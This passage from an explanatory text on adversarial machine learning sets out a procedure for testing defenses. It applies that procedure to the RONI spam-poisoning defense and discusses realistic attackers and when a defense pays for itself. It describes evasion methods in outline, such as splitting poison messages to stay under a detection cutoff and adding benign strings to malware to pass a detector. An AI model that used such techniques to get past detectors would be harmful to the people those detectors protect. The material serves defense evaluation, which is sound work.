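Each team chose which defenses to attack, so these counts are not a failure rate for all defenses. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, and they don't claim that the ideas are worthless. In 2025 and 2026, most of the language model safeguards that researchers attacked adaptively also failed.

### A test procedure

The following steps apply to any of the defenses described so far.

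1. **State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.** Assume that he knows the method, and list whatever he is not supposed to know.
2. **Measure the clean cost.** Use data without attacks, and include unusual but legitimate cases.
3. **Run the original attack.** A defense that fails here needs no further testing.
4. **Let the attacker optimize against the defense.** Give him the full description and attack the complete system, since *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that several weak defenses can fall together.
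5. **Increase the attack's strength until the defense fails.**
6. **If it doesn't fail, look for a fault in the attack.**

In the first step, something should count as secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it by sending queries, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Anagram's mask is easy to replace, but an attacker who sees the detector's verdicts can extract it. The attacker's budget should include working time. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which four teams got all ten of their phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners used only 320 queries, but it took two people up to 42 days. One person working alone needed 608 queries and 12 days.

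In the fourth step, the tester should count the defense as failing on an input if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the inputs, but on different halves. The classifier's accuracy averaged over the two attacks is 50%, but an attacker who can use both fools it on every input.

The fifth step produces a curve of accuracy against attack strength, which Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. A classifier that is more accurate without an attack may lose accuracy sooner as the attack gets stronger. The tester should also vary the defense's settings, because a stricter setting doesn't always protect better. Koh and colleagues found that a heavier complexity penalty can make a classifier easier to poison. The penalty leaves the model less able to fit the few poisoned points, and points that a model fits badly continue to influence its training.

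For the sixth step, a few checks reveal most faulty attacks. A longer search should do at least as well as a short one, and a careful attack should beat random changes of the same size. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied such checks to Sabre, a defense against altered images. Its inventors had reported higher accuracy against an attack with 100 steps than against one with a single step, which suggests the longer attack was broken. Correcting one line of code defeated Sabre.

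The checks can also support a defense. After reducing the detectors' accuracy to 11%, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of search steps and restarted from ten random points. Accuracy fell by only about one more percentage point, so they concluded their attack was probably close to the best possible.

Running a standard set of attacks is useful only as a preliminary check. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any known attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack, an automated tool, had already tested four of the 13 defenses they examined. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. A defender who changes the defense after a test has to repeat the fourth step, because the old attack was designed for the old version.

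### The procedure applied to RONI

The attacker knows how RONI works, including the set sizes and the cutoff of three standard deviations, but not which trusted messages the defender will draw. He can write the body of a message but not its headers, and he can supply 1% of the training mail, which the user labels as spam. Describing the attacker shows that RONI depends on trusted mail, because the defender has to decide whether that mail could already include the attacker's 1%.

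On an ordinary inbox with no attack, RONI lowers accuracy on legitimate mail by about two percentage points and makes training about a hundred times slower. Repeating the measurement with contributors whose data differ shows how poorly the quiz set fits their data, as the federated test by Fung and colleagues did.

**Original attack.** RONI stops the dictionary attack but lets most focused messages through, a weakness that the Berkeley group found itself.

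In an optimized attack, the attacker builds his own copy of RONI, using public mail in place of the user's. He writes a message, measures its effect on the copy, and removes words until the loss is about half the cutoff, which leaves a margin for differences between his mail and the user's. He puts the removed words into further messages until he has covered the whole dictionary. This step shows that RONI does not limit the combined harm of many mild messages. Neither Berkeley paper included such a test. Suciu and colleagues came close to one in 2018 with StingRay.

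The 2010 results for RONI against dictionary attacks cover only one attack strength, with attack messages making up 1% of the training mail. A fuller test would measure what share of the mail the attacker needs to do full damage with and without RONI, which would show how much harder RONI makes the attack. In a focused attack, the strength is the share of the target's words that the attacker guesses, and RONI already fails when that share is 30%.

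If the split dictionary does no harm, the tester should switch RONI off and train on all the parts. If the filter still works, the attack was too weak to test RONI.

A test can also be unfair to a defense if it ignores the conditions under which the inventors claimed protection. Carlini and colleagues say that such an attack doesn't count as a break. By that standard, the malware result of Suciu and colleagues doesn't strictly refute the original claim for RONI, which assumed trusted data that they didn't give it.

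### The attackers who turn up

A defense that fails the fourth step may still be worth having if few real attackers would go to that much trouble. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should assume attackers with full knowledge, but argue that companies should spend their limited money on the attacks they are likely to face. To decide what to spend, a company would weigh the attacker's costs and gains against the cost of the defense and the losses it would prevent.

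They support this with an account of how Facebook fights spam. The classifier that judges a post's content is the last of four layers. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behavior. A spammer who sends thousands of test posts to study the content classifier will probably run into the first layer, and he usually can't tell which layer blocked him. Testing the content classifier alone therefore overstates what he can do.

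The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues that phishers rely on simple tricks is less conclusive. In July 2022 a commercial detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, and they looked through about 4,600 of these to find the 100 they studied. This sample would have missed any page by a more skilled attacker that the detector accepted with high confidence.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that much of the research on altered images assumes the attacker may make only tiny changes. Somebody who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with this to see the fight. So a realistic attacker may know less than the one in a worst-case test but have more freedom to alter the input. They exempt some of the work on spam and malware from this criticism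 because it describes plausible attackers.

If attackers choose a method first and don't react to the defense, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them. Even a detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated might work well in that case, but it stops working once attackers adapt to it.

### What the defender would have to measure

In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculated when a defense against test-time attacks pays for itself. They assume that every attack succeeds against an ordinary model and none against the defended one, and that all errors cost the same. The defense is then worth having if

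z < A · p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the defense gives up. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the defense may cost at most 0.95 percentage points. The answer changes if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. By the same reasoning, if a successful attack costs ten times as much, the defense may cost up to 8.7 points.

The 2010 figures for RONI allow a similar estimate. RONI lowers the share of legitimate mail that the filter labels correctly from 97% to 95% when there is no attack, and raises it from 47% to 95% during an attack with the Usenet list. If q is the share of weeks with such an attack, RONI breaks even when 48q = 2(1 − q), so q is 4%, or about two weeks a year. If half of the attackers split their dictionaries and RONI does nothing against them, the break-even point rises to about 8%. This estimate leaves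 out RONI's added computing time and the extra spam it catches.

The defender has to know how often attacks happen and how many attackers adapt to the defense. To estimate how often attacks happen, Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions. The same method works for training mail. If 1% of the mail consists of attack messages, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer has to read the messages and not just check the labels, because attack messages labeled as spam are labeled correctly.

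For the second, the defender can compare RONI's measurements from before and after he introduced it. If many more messages now fall just short of the cutoff, attackers may be writing them to stay under it. The defender also needs the fourth step's result, which shows how much he would lose once attackers adapt, and an estimate of how long he would take to notice that they had. An attack rate measured last year may no longer hold, since a defense that blocks the simple attacks gives attackers a reason to try others.

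Raff and colleagues based their own estimates of attack rates on judgment. They put the rate of poisoning near zero for an average company, but that may not hold for one that trains on open web text. They accept that some products need models that withstand well-informed attackers, and give the antivirus program Cylance as an example. Anyone could install it and take it apart, and attackers could find the text strings it treated as signs of a harmless file. Adding those strings to malicious programs got them past the detector, much as adding good words had got spam past filters in 2005.
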